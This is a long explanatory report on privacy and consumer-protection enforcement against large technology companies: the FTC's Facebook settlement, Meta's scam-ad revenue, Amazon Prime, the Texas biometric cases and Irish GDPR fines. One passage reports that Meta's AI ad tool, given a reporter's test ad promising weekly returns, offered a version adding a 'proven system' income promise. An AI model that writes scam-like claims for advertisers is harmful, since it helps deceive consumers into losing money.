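The new order lasts twenty years and mostly regulates how Facebook makes decisions. The board had to set up an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board can remove its members. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with the order, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it. It also has thirty days to report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

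A few terms restrict what Facebook may do with data. For example, it cannot use phone numbers for advertising if it collected them for security, and it needs express consent for new uses of facial recognition.

In return, Facebook received an unusually broad release from liability. The release covers "all consumer-protection claims known by the FTC prior to June 12, 2019" under Section 5 (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2019). It extends to Facebook's officers and directors, and Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. According to Chopra, the FTC also gave up all claims over past breaches of the 2012 order, including breaches it did not know about.

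### The majority and the dissenters

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Joe Simons, the chairman, called the penalty "all the more remarkable given the FTC's limited authority", as Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019) reported. The penalty was almost twenty times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere in the world. The majority also noted that nobody could be sure what a court would award at trial.

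Wilson defended the conditions more than the penalty. She said the FTC could not remove Zuckerberg but could install "speed bumps" that prevented him from deciding alone how Facebook handled data. She thought Congress should decide what data all companies may collect, and that it would be wrong to settle that question through one company's case. In the 1970s, courts and Congress had criticised the FTC for overstepping its authority.

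Chopra replied that the conditions required paperwork and hardly limited what Facebook could collect. He compared them to ordering carmakers to list the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install any. The new order also relied on outside assessors, although PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook under the old order while the violations happened.

Chopra objected that nobody had compared the penalty with what Facebook gained. In 2012 the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million for breaking an order, more than five times the $4 million it estimated Google had earned from the violation. By that standard, $5 billion would be enough only if Facebook had gained less than about $900 million. Chopra believed Facebook had gained well over $5 billion, because misleading settings had kept data flowing to the developers who made its platform valuable. He published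 no estimate of his own, so the size of the gain remains in dispute, but he did establish that the majority cited no estimate of it to justify the penalty.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* noted that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, but it doesn't show whether the fine exceeded Facebook's gain from the violations. The penalty equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

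The release for executives is harder to defend than the size of the penalty. Chopra complained that the majority could not cite a deposition of Zuckerberg or any other officer, so it was forgiving people whose role it had not fully investigated. He noted that the FTC routinely investigates and charges the heads of small firms, including over privacy. In the same affair, it brought a case against Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, while releasing Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of Facebook's votes, which was a good reason to question him under oath before granting the release, even if it is easier to prove what the head of a small firm did personally.

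Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. According to MediaPost's *Facebook's $5 Billion Settlement With FTC Over 'Stunning' Privacy Violations Granted Approval*, he found the alleged conduct "stunning" but deferred to the FTC's judgement. He also wrote that the allegations "call into question the adequacy of laws" on how technology companies treat personal data, as Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020) also reported.

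### The loss of a route to refunds

In 2019 the FTC had another way to get money from Facebook. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency seek an injunction directly in federal court, and for decades judges had read it as also allowing refunds for consumers and the surrender of unlawful gains. Chopra thought the FTC should have considered using Section 13(b), since it required neither a previous order nor help from the Justice Department.

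The Supreme Court closed this route in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-loan companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b). The justices held unanimously that "injunction" in that section covers orders about a company's conduct, not payments for past harm.

The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the same act, but it must usually win an administrative case first and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A three-year time limit also applies. The agency can skip the administrative case only if the company broke one of its formal trade rules.

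The *AMG* ruling left penalties for breaking an order untouched, so the FTC could still seek $5 billion from Facebook on the same basis. But a company with no previous order has much less to fear than before 2021. The ruling therefore made federal enforcement more uneven, even though no one at the FTC chose to be lenient.

### New Mexico's $25 billion

The federal release did not bind the states. In December 2019 Chopra told a meeting of state attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). New Mexico sued in 2021 over the deception behind the Cambridge Analytica affair. In September 2026 a jury found Meta liable for more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer-protection law, and on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered it to pay $25 billion. He found that the deception was intentional and called Facebook's statements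 part of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public" (Picchi, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*).

New Mexico did not need an earlier order to seek penalties. Its award is about $12,000 for each resident, while the FTC's penalty was about $27 for each daily Facebook user in the United States and Canada.

Meta will appeal, and the award may shrink. The award is roughly $580 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the courts count violations. Meta's lawyers argued that the state had failed to prove harm and that an award many times larger than $3.4 billion would be unconstitutional. The jury also rejected the state's claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Even if the award fell to $3.4 billion, it would be about $1,600 per resident, or sixty times the federal figure per user.

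New Mexico's success undermines the idea that $5 billion was close to the most any American enforcer could hope for. It doesn't prove that the FTC could have won as much in 2019, because the state sued under a different statute and took its case to a jury, while the FTC settled before trial. Schuettler reported that Meta's shares traded 2% higher after the ruling and that the company was worth $1.8 trillion.

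### What Meta's staff knew about scam advertisements

Estimates of what Meta gained from fraudulent advertising on its platforms, and of the penalty it expected, are public because Reuters obtained internal documents and began reporting on them in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

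According to a document from November 2024, the advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The document said this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Elsewhere, staff treated fines as certain and expected them to be up to $1 billion. According to the November document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to, rather than voluntarily vetting advertisers more strictly.

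Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If those systems accurately gave each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them. A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but 95% is a demanding standard for refusing to sell someone an advertisement, which is a much milder step than a criminal conviction.

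Advertisers below the threshold had to pay more to win Meta's advertising auctions. These "penalty bids" made scams less profitable and reduced their number, but Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement it sold. Meta gave large customers more leeway before blocking them. It blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

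In early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in total. That limit was about $135 million over six months, less than 4% of what Meta earned from the legally riskiest advertisements in that period. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue that came from fraudulent advertising, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

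Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he would not give a corrected figure. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in eighteen months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. These figures don't show how many scams remained, so Meta could still have been earning billions from fraud.

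### Whether the expected penalty could deter Meta

If the gain in Becker's model is the $7 billion a year from the legally riskiest advertisements and the penalty is $1 billion, the probability of the penalty would have to exceed 700% to deter Meta, which is impossible. Even if Meta were certain to pay $1 billion every year, it would keep $6 billion.

The $7 billion overstates Meta's gain, because revenue is not profit and because Meta can resell the space. If it bans a fraudster, the next-highest bidder in the auction gets the slot, usually for a little less. Meta's true gain from not banning the fraudster is that difference in price, plus whatever it would have lost by banning honest advertisers by mistake. Nobody outside Meta knows this number, so the table also shows an invented case in which Meta recovers $5 billion of the $7 billion by selling the space to others.

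| Penalty | Probability needed if the gain is $7 billion | Probability needed if the gain is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the most Meta expected | Impossible | Impossible |
| $5 billion, as in the FTC's 2019 settlement | Impossible | Above 40% |
| $25 billion, as in New Mexico's 2026 judgment | Above 28% | Above 8% |

Even if it were certain, a $1 billion fine would be enough only if Meta could recover more than six-sevenths of the revenue. These calculations also assume one penalty for each year of misconduct. If regulators took three years to act and then imposed a single fine, the gain would triple, and so would the probability of punishment needed to offset it.

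The sum leaves out several costs that strengthen the case for stopping the advertisements. Users who lose money may leave, and honest brands may not want to appear beside frauds. Private lawsuits can add damages to any fine, and a court can order changes that cost more than the fine. New laws are another risk. Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of risks for 2025, and one analysis estimated that European and British rules making it liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

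A penalty has to outweigh the compliance costs a company saves by breaking the law, as well as the revenue it keeps. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%, or almost $8 billion a year at 2024 levels.

### How Taiwan changed the sum

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. When Meta's response disappointed regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta was earning about $342 million a year in Taiwan from advertisements that broke its rules on fraud and banned goods, equal to about 1,900 such fines. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's profit there, and Meta hurried to comply before the deadline.

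Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam advertisements then fell by 96%, although it had also built its own scanning system and a complaints portal. After tests in Taiwan and Singapore, Meta attributed an immediate drop of up to 29% to verification itself. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations. A small total in fines can mean that a threat worked, so the money collected is an incomplete measure of enforcement.

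Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, so Meta recovered much of the revenue and users there suffered more of the harm. A rule in one small market can deter a company there without making the practice unprofitable overall.

### The lawsuits and Section 230

After the first Reuters article, two US senators urged the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate. The SEC was already looking into financial scams on Meta's platforms, according to Meta's documents. The European Commission formally requested information from Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. In September, three users who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency scams also sued, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

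On 22 October 2026, the day after New Mexico's judgment, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertising. It is seeking penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year.

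The main legal obstacle to such cases is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. A newspaper that knowingly prints a fraudulent advertisement may be liable for it, but a website generally is not, and courts have held that warning the website about the content does not remove its immunity. Evidence from the internal documents that Meta knew about the fraud therefore does not by itself defeat the defence.

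The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million under a non-prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors over advertisements by Canadian pharmacies that unlawfully sold drugs to Americans. To convict Meta of fraud, however, the government would have to prove a guilty state of mind, and tolerating suspicious advertisers is not the same as intending to defraud their victims.

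Section 230 also does not protect a company's own statements. If Meta told users that it worked hard to stop scams while rejecting measures it knew would help, a state can allege that Meta itself deceived them, whoever wrote the advertisements. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users sue over Meta's alleged contractual promise to act against fraudulent advertisements, but held that Section 230 barred claims such as negligence. The Consumer Federation of America is contesting the same defence in its own suit against Meta. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) quotes papers in which the federation argued that Meta might like "sweeping immunity, but that is not the law".

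A company also loses the immunity for content that it helped to create. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, therefore stresses the allegation that Meta helped scammers design their advertisements and find the people most likely to respond. The targeting claim could fail, because courts have often treated neutral tools, which work the same way for every customer, as part of ordinary publishing.

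The claim about design may be stronger now that Meta's software writes advertisements. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the company's controls by placing advertisements that asked whether people wanted a 10% return every week. Meta's AI tool offered him ten new versions. One included the line "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system", a promise Horwitz had not made. He didn't use it, but if a scammer had, Meta would find it harder to argue that somebody else had provided the content.

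## Amazon Prime and the Texas privacy settlements: when existing law produced large penalties

Unlike Facebook in 2011, Amazon risked a penalty for a first offence when the FTC sued it over Prime, its paid membership. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty, over how it signed customers up. By then, in privacy settlements, Texas had secured $1.4 billion from Meta and agreed on $1.375 billion with Google.

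These settlements are strong evidence against the claim that large technology companies escape existing law. The newest statute behind them dates from 2010.

### Joining and leaving Prime

Amazon usually showed shoppers who did not belong to Prime several offers to join during checkout. One version of the page had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Clicking it enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase. To continue without joining, the shopper had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), which reproduces the screens. Amazon charged the saved cards of shoppers who enrolled, either at once or after a free trial, and kept charging until they cancelled.

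Amazon internally called its online cancellation process Iliad. Members had to confirm on three pages in a row that they wanted to leave. The first page had a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits", but clicking it did not cancel the membership. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, partly because the European Commission had raised concerns, but did not change it for American customers until October 2022.

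Amazon's staff had discussed these problems for years, and one document described accidental sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer". The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleged that executives rejected or reversed clearer designs because they would reduce subscriber numbers. It also alleged that the senior vice president Russell Grandinetti told staff at a meeting in June 2019 not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. The executives testified that they worked constantly to improve the customer experience and never thought the screens were deceptive.

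### The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act

The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. ROSCA covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as with a subscription that renews automatically. The seller must clearly disclose all important terms before obtaining billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

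Congress also made a violation of ROSCA equivalent to a violation of a formal FTC trade rule, which gave the agency two powers it lacks under Section 5 alone. It could seek penalties for a first violation if Amazon knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. It could also ask a court for refunds without first winning an administrative case, so the Supreme Court's 2021 *AMG* ruling did not block them.

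### What the judge decided before trial

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case in his *Order* (2024). In September 2025, days before the trial, he ruled for the FTC on part of the case.

Chun ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA because the screenshots showed that it collected billing details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on a later one. Amazon replied that it disclosed the terms when it got consent to *use* the details. ROSCA requires disclosure before the seller obtains them, so Chun held that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon.

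The judge left the broader questions to the jury because both sides had evidence. Amazon's experts thought that shoppers were familiar with this kind of design and could easily complete the cancellation. Several employees testified that few people joined by accident. Customers could also cancel by phone, email or online chat. The FTC had surveys that contradicted Amazon's evidence, and evidence that customers rarely used these other ways to cancel.

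The penalty also depended on what Amazon knew. Amazon argued that the FTC had never told it the screens were unlawful, although the agency alleged violations going back to 2014. The FTC replied that it had told Amazon of the investigation in 2021, and that an early submission from the company described Prime in ROSCA's own terms. Chun left the question of Amazon's knowledge to the jury too. But he rejected Amazon's argument that the FTC had sued too late for any penalty, because each unlawful charge counted as a new violation, however long the practice had gone on.

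The FTC had also sued three executives: Grandinetti, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani. To make an executive personally liable, the agency had to prove that he took part in the violations or had authority to control them. It also had to prove that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out. It did not have to prove that he intended to defraud anyone. Chun ruled that Lindsay and Ghani met this test, so they would be liable for whatever violations the FTC proved against Amazon. The evidence on Grandinetti was more mixed, and Chun left his case to the jury.

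### The Amazon settlement

The trial was expected to last 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), but Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, two days after opening arguments. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, which the FTC called its largest ever for breaking a rule, and to put $1.5 billion into a fund to refund an estimated 35 million customers.

The FTC overstated the refunds when it described them as "full relief". The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) caps each refund at $51, while a year of Prime costs $139. Someone who unknowingly paid for a full year at that price would get back little more than a third. The refunds also exclude people whose only accidental sign-up or failed cancellation came before June 2019. At least $1 billion must reach customers,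 but anything left over returns to Amazon, so the company could pay closer to $2 billion. Claims closed on 27 July 2026, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement*, and Amazon expected to pay them late in the year.

The order also requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon said these terms largely matched what it already did (Alonzo, 2025). If so, the order changed little, though Amazon had made some of the changes earlier under pressure from regulators. It shortened Iliad to two pages in March 2023, three months before the FTC sued.

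The order binds Lindsay and Ghani for three years but does not require them to pay anything. The FTC dropped its case against Grandinetti, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025). The outcome was therefore milder than the title of Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) suggests. Still, the FTC went much further with these executives than it had with Mark Zuckerberg in 2019.

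A common objection to settlements is that the company admits nothing. Amazon neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations, and Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quoted its statement that it and its executives had "always followed the law". The objection is weaker here than in Facebook's case because Chun had already found one violation. But because Amazon settled, no jury will decide who was right about the clarity of the screens or the difficulty of cancelling.

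### Texas's biometric law

Texas forbids businesses to capture certain body measurements for a commercial purpose unless they first inform the person and get consent. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and records of hand or face geometry. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 503.001* does not require proof of intent or knowledge. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it.

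In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which used facial recognition to suggest the names of people in photographs. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that Facebook switched it on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade ran the software on almost every face in the photographs they uploaded. Texas sued in February 2022, in its first case under the biometric law, which had been in force since 2009.

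Meta called the suit meritless. It agreed to settle in May 2024, just over a week before the trial (Torralva, 2024, *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data*), and will pay the $1.4 billion over five years. Only 56,000 violations at the maximum rate would add up to that sum, and Texas alleged that Meta had captured the faces of millions of people. Even one million violations could have brought penalties of up to $25 billion, so Meta had good reason to avoid a trial even if it thought it would probably win.

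Texas also filed two suits against Google in 2022. One concerned location tracking and the "Incognito" browsing mode, and relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The other concerned biometric data. Google settled both for a total of $1.375 billion. A Google spokesman said they were "a raft of old claims", many of them already resolved elsewhere, about policies the company had long since changed (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025).

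He had a point about other states, but the comparison also shows how uneven the results were. In late 2022, 40 states had settled with Google for a combined $390 million. Texas alone got about three and a half times as much, although its suits covered more practices.

### The private lawyers

Texas hired private law firms for the Meta and Google cases and agreed to pay them only if the state recovered money. Keller Postman and McKool Smith billed $136 million for the Meta case, almost 10% of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). Keller Postman's share came to more than $3,300 per recorded hour. Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026).

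These arrangements let a state take on a company with a far larger legal budget without risking much public money. They also give the lawyers a reason to pursue rich defendants and to prefer large payments over changes in conduct. The choice of firm can also raise doubts. ProPublica reported that Zina Bash, who co-led the Meta case for Keller Postman, had left Paxton's office for the firm about a year before it won the contract. These concerns don't weaken the claims against Meta, but they give states a reason to publish their contracts and explain how they chose the firms.

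### How large the sums were

The table compares each settlement with the company's worldwide revenue in the last full year before the settlement. For Google, the table uses the revenue of its parent, Alphabet.

| Settlement | Sum | Annual revenue | Days of revenue | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and the FTC, 2025 | $2.5 billion | $638 billion | 1.4 | Sign-up since 2014, cancellation since 2016 |
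| Meta and Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | $135 billion | 3.8 | More than a decade from 2011 |
| Google and Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | $350 billion | 1.4 | Biometric data since at least 2015 |

For deterrence, the size of a penalty relative to what the company gained from the violation matters more than its size relative to total revenue. Critics often use total revenue. The Race to the Bottom's *Amazon's Prime Problem* noted that Amazon takes in $2.5 billion about every 33 hours. But that revenue includes groceries and cloud computing, which had nothing to do with Prime's sign-up page, and most of Meta's and Google's revenue comes from outside Texas.

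Amazon's penalty can be roughly compared with its gain, though nobody has published the figures that would settle which was larger. The settlement comes to about $71 for each of the 35 million affected customers, or roughly half a year's membership at the current price. If the average affected customer paid more than that for an unwanted membership, Amazon may have come out ahead. If Amazon had expected only a one in two chance of having to pay, the break-even point would be about $36. Prime members also shop more, which adds to the gain, while the cost of delivering their parcels reduces it. If Amazon's employees were right that few people joined by accident, $2.5 billion could easily exceed the gain.

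The gain from the Texas conduct is even harder to estimate, because neither company sold the face data as a separate product. Meta's settlement comes to roughly $45 per Texan. Meta had already settled for $650 million in Illinois, where people can sue under a similar law themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit* (2024). Illinois has fewer than half as many residents as Texas, so the two settlements were similar per resident.

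### Why these cases succeeded

The FTC benefited most clearly from a narrow rule. Chun could decide whether Amazon asked for billing details too early by looking at the screens in order. Deciding whether the same screens were "clear" or the cancellation "simple" would have taken weeks of expert testimony. Texas's biometric law is similarly specific because it requires a company to ask before recording the geometry of a face.

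Both laws also allowed penalties for a first violation, so the companies risked having to pay them if they lost at trial. Sony BMG and Facebook had not faced that risk in their earlier cases with the FTC, Facebook's in 2011. Internal documents increased Amazon's risk because the jury would have read employees' descriptions of the problem.

The enforcers also had the means and motivation to continue. The FTC's inquiry began in 2021 during the first Trump administration, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*. The agency sued under President Biden and settled under Trump, whose FTC chairman promptly claimed a victory for "the Trump-Vance FTC". Subscription traps annoy voters of both parties, which probably made the case easier to sustain. Paxton, an elected Republican, had prioritized suits against large technology companies and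 publicized each record settlement.

An imminent trial seems to have influenced Amazon's and Meta's settlements, but it cannot explain Google's. Google had won lower-court rulings in both of its cases early in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025) reported, and one of the cases was before the state supreme court when the settlement talks became public. Perhaps Google feared losing there and then facing a jury with $25,000 per violation at stake. Meta's settlement had also given Texas an amount to ask for.

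New Mexico won in court against Meta in 2026 under a general consumer-protection law, which suggests that a narrow rule is useful but not essential. Like the other laws, that law allowed a penalty for each violation without requiring an earlier order. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) describes such penalties as one reason that state consumer-protection laws are powerful against AI companies too. States often don't have to prove that any individual suffered damage.

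But a suitable law has little effect until someone enforces it. In the fifteen years after Congress passed ROSCA, the FTC obtained civil penalties under it in only three cases, the third against Amazon. Texas could have sought $25,000 per violation from Facebook as soon as Tag Suggestions appeared, but it waited almost eleven years to sue.

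## European data-protection law: a strong new statute enforced unevenly

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a large-scale test of whether a new technology statute cures weak enforcement. It allows large fines for a first offence, a power the FTC mostly lacks. Ireland enforces it against many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. By September 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed fines of about €4.5 billion and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

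### Large fines and a home regulator

The GDPR requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using information about people, to explain what they do with it, and to keep it secure. Every member state has its own regulator, which can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, as the Austrian campaign group noyb explains. Turnover here means the whole corporate group's worldwide revenue. The regulator can impose a fine without first issuing an order, and it doesn't have to prove intent, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that negligence is enough.

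Regulators have set fines well below the maximum. The largest so far is the €1.2 billion fine Meta received in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the maximum was roughly $4.7 billion and the fine was a little over a quarter of that.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company that operates in several member states answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. This spares companies from dealing with some thirty regulators that might give conflicting orders. Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn, Microsoft and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them.

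### How a cross-border case proceeds

A typical case has five stages:

1. Someone complains to a regulator, usually the one in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead regulator. The lead regulator can also open an inquiry itself.
2. The lead regulator investigates, lets the company respond to its provisional findings, and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
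3. Those regulators have four weeks to object, and the lead regulator can revise its draft to satisfy them.
4. If it refuses, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead regulator.
5. The lead regulator issues the final decision, and the company can appeal to the courts of that country.

The fourth stage has made a large difference. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp, which Meta owns, up to €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. Other regulators objected, and after the board's ruling the fine rose to €225 million, as ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* describes. In the case that ended with Meta's €1.2 billion fine, Ireland had proposed to stop the data transfers without a fine, but the board ordered it to impose one.

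*5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that the board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases. Only one other country had ever lost such a vote, and only once. The percentage comes from fewer than ten Irish decisions, but the contrast with other countries still suggests that Ireland was more lenient than its peers. However, Ireland's regulator, unlike those peers, had to defend the larger fines in an Irish court.

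The board can also order a lead regulator to investigate further. In 2022 it told Ireland to look into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were using especially sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that Ireland sued, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025. Other regulators can therefore make an Irish decision broader and harsher, but they have no comparable way to speed it up.

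### What happens after the decision

Most of the time in TikTok's case went to Ireland's investigation and drafting, which took more than three years. Ireland opened an inquiry in September 2021 into whether TikTok unlawfully gave staff in China access to European users' data. It sent its draft decision to the other regulators in February 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*. None of them forced a vote, and the final decision followed in about ten weeks.

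The decision fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to suspend the orders in the meantime, arguing that compliance would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. The court granted the suspension in November 2025, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in April 2026, as the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute* reported.

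In June 2026 the High Court rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds of appeal and upheld the finding that it had broken the law, according to *The TikTok Decision* by the law firm Arthur Cox. But the judge told the regulator to reconsider its ban on data transfers to China and left the size of the fine for a separate judgment. TikTok could therefore keep sending data there almost five years after the inquiry began, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

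TikTok also gave the inquiry false information by maintaining that it stored no European data on servers in China, then admitting in April 2025 that it had stored a limited amount there. Uber's security chief was convicted of a crime for hiding a breach from the FTC, while TikTok has so far faced only a second inquiry. The cases differ because a jury found that the security chief had acted deliberately, whereas TikTok said that it had discovered the problem in February 2025 and reported it itself.

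### The fines and the money collected

These are the largest fines that Ireland has imposed under the GDPR. It had collected none of them by September 2026.

| Company | Year of decision | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | 2023 | €1.2 billion | Data transfers to the United States |
| TikTok | 2025 | €530 million | Data transfers to China |
| Meta (Instagram) | 2022 | €405 million | Children's data |
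| Google | 2026 | €403 million | Location data |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 2022 | €390 million | Personalised advertising |
| TikTok | 2023 | €345 million | Children's data |
| LinkedIn | 2024 | €310 million | Personalised advertising |

In April 2026 the Data Protection Commission listed 35 fines, worth €4.04 billion in total. It had collected 19 of the 22 fines on hospitals, councils, banks and other organisations outside the technology industry, but only two of the 13 on large technology companies (€17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter). Appeals were holding up the other eleven, which made up more than 99% of the €4.04 billion.

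Irish legislation, not the GDPR, delays the collection of fines. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and no court can do that while an appeal is pending. Even an organisation that accepts its punishment has to wait. Dublin's education board admitted everything in a 2025 case and apologised, but its €125,000 fine, the only one Ireland collected that year, still needed a court hearing six months later.

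The appeals have moved slowly, partly because nobody had settled the basic rules. In December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the High Court spent three days hearing arguments about what kind of appeal LinkedIn was entitled to bring. One issue was whether companies could introduce evidence they had never shown the regulator. In one of Meta's appeals, the High Court agreed to wait for a related case in the EU courts, and the regulator had to go to the Court of Appeal to get Meta's appeal moving again.

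The figure of €20 million makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because uncollected fines have not been cancelled. If a company can earn 4% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying five years late reduces the fine's real cost by about 18%. The chance that a court will cut or annul the fine could matter more, as could any profit the company makes from continuing the practice while it appeals.

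### How long cases take and how few end in a fine

Google's September 2026 fine was for conduct between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). The inquiry had taken more than six years. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company behind Tinder €11 million after an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. Another Irish inquiry, into Google's advertising data, was still awaiting preliminary conclusions in late 2025 (Newman, 2025, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*).

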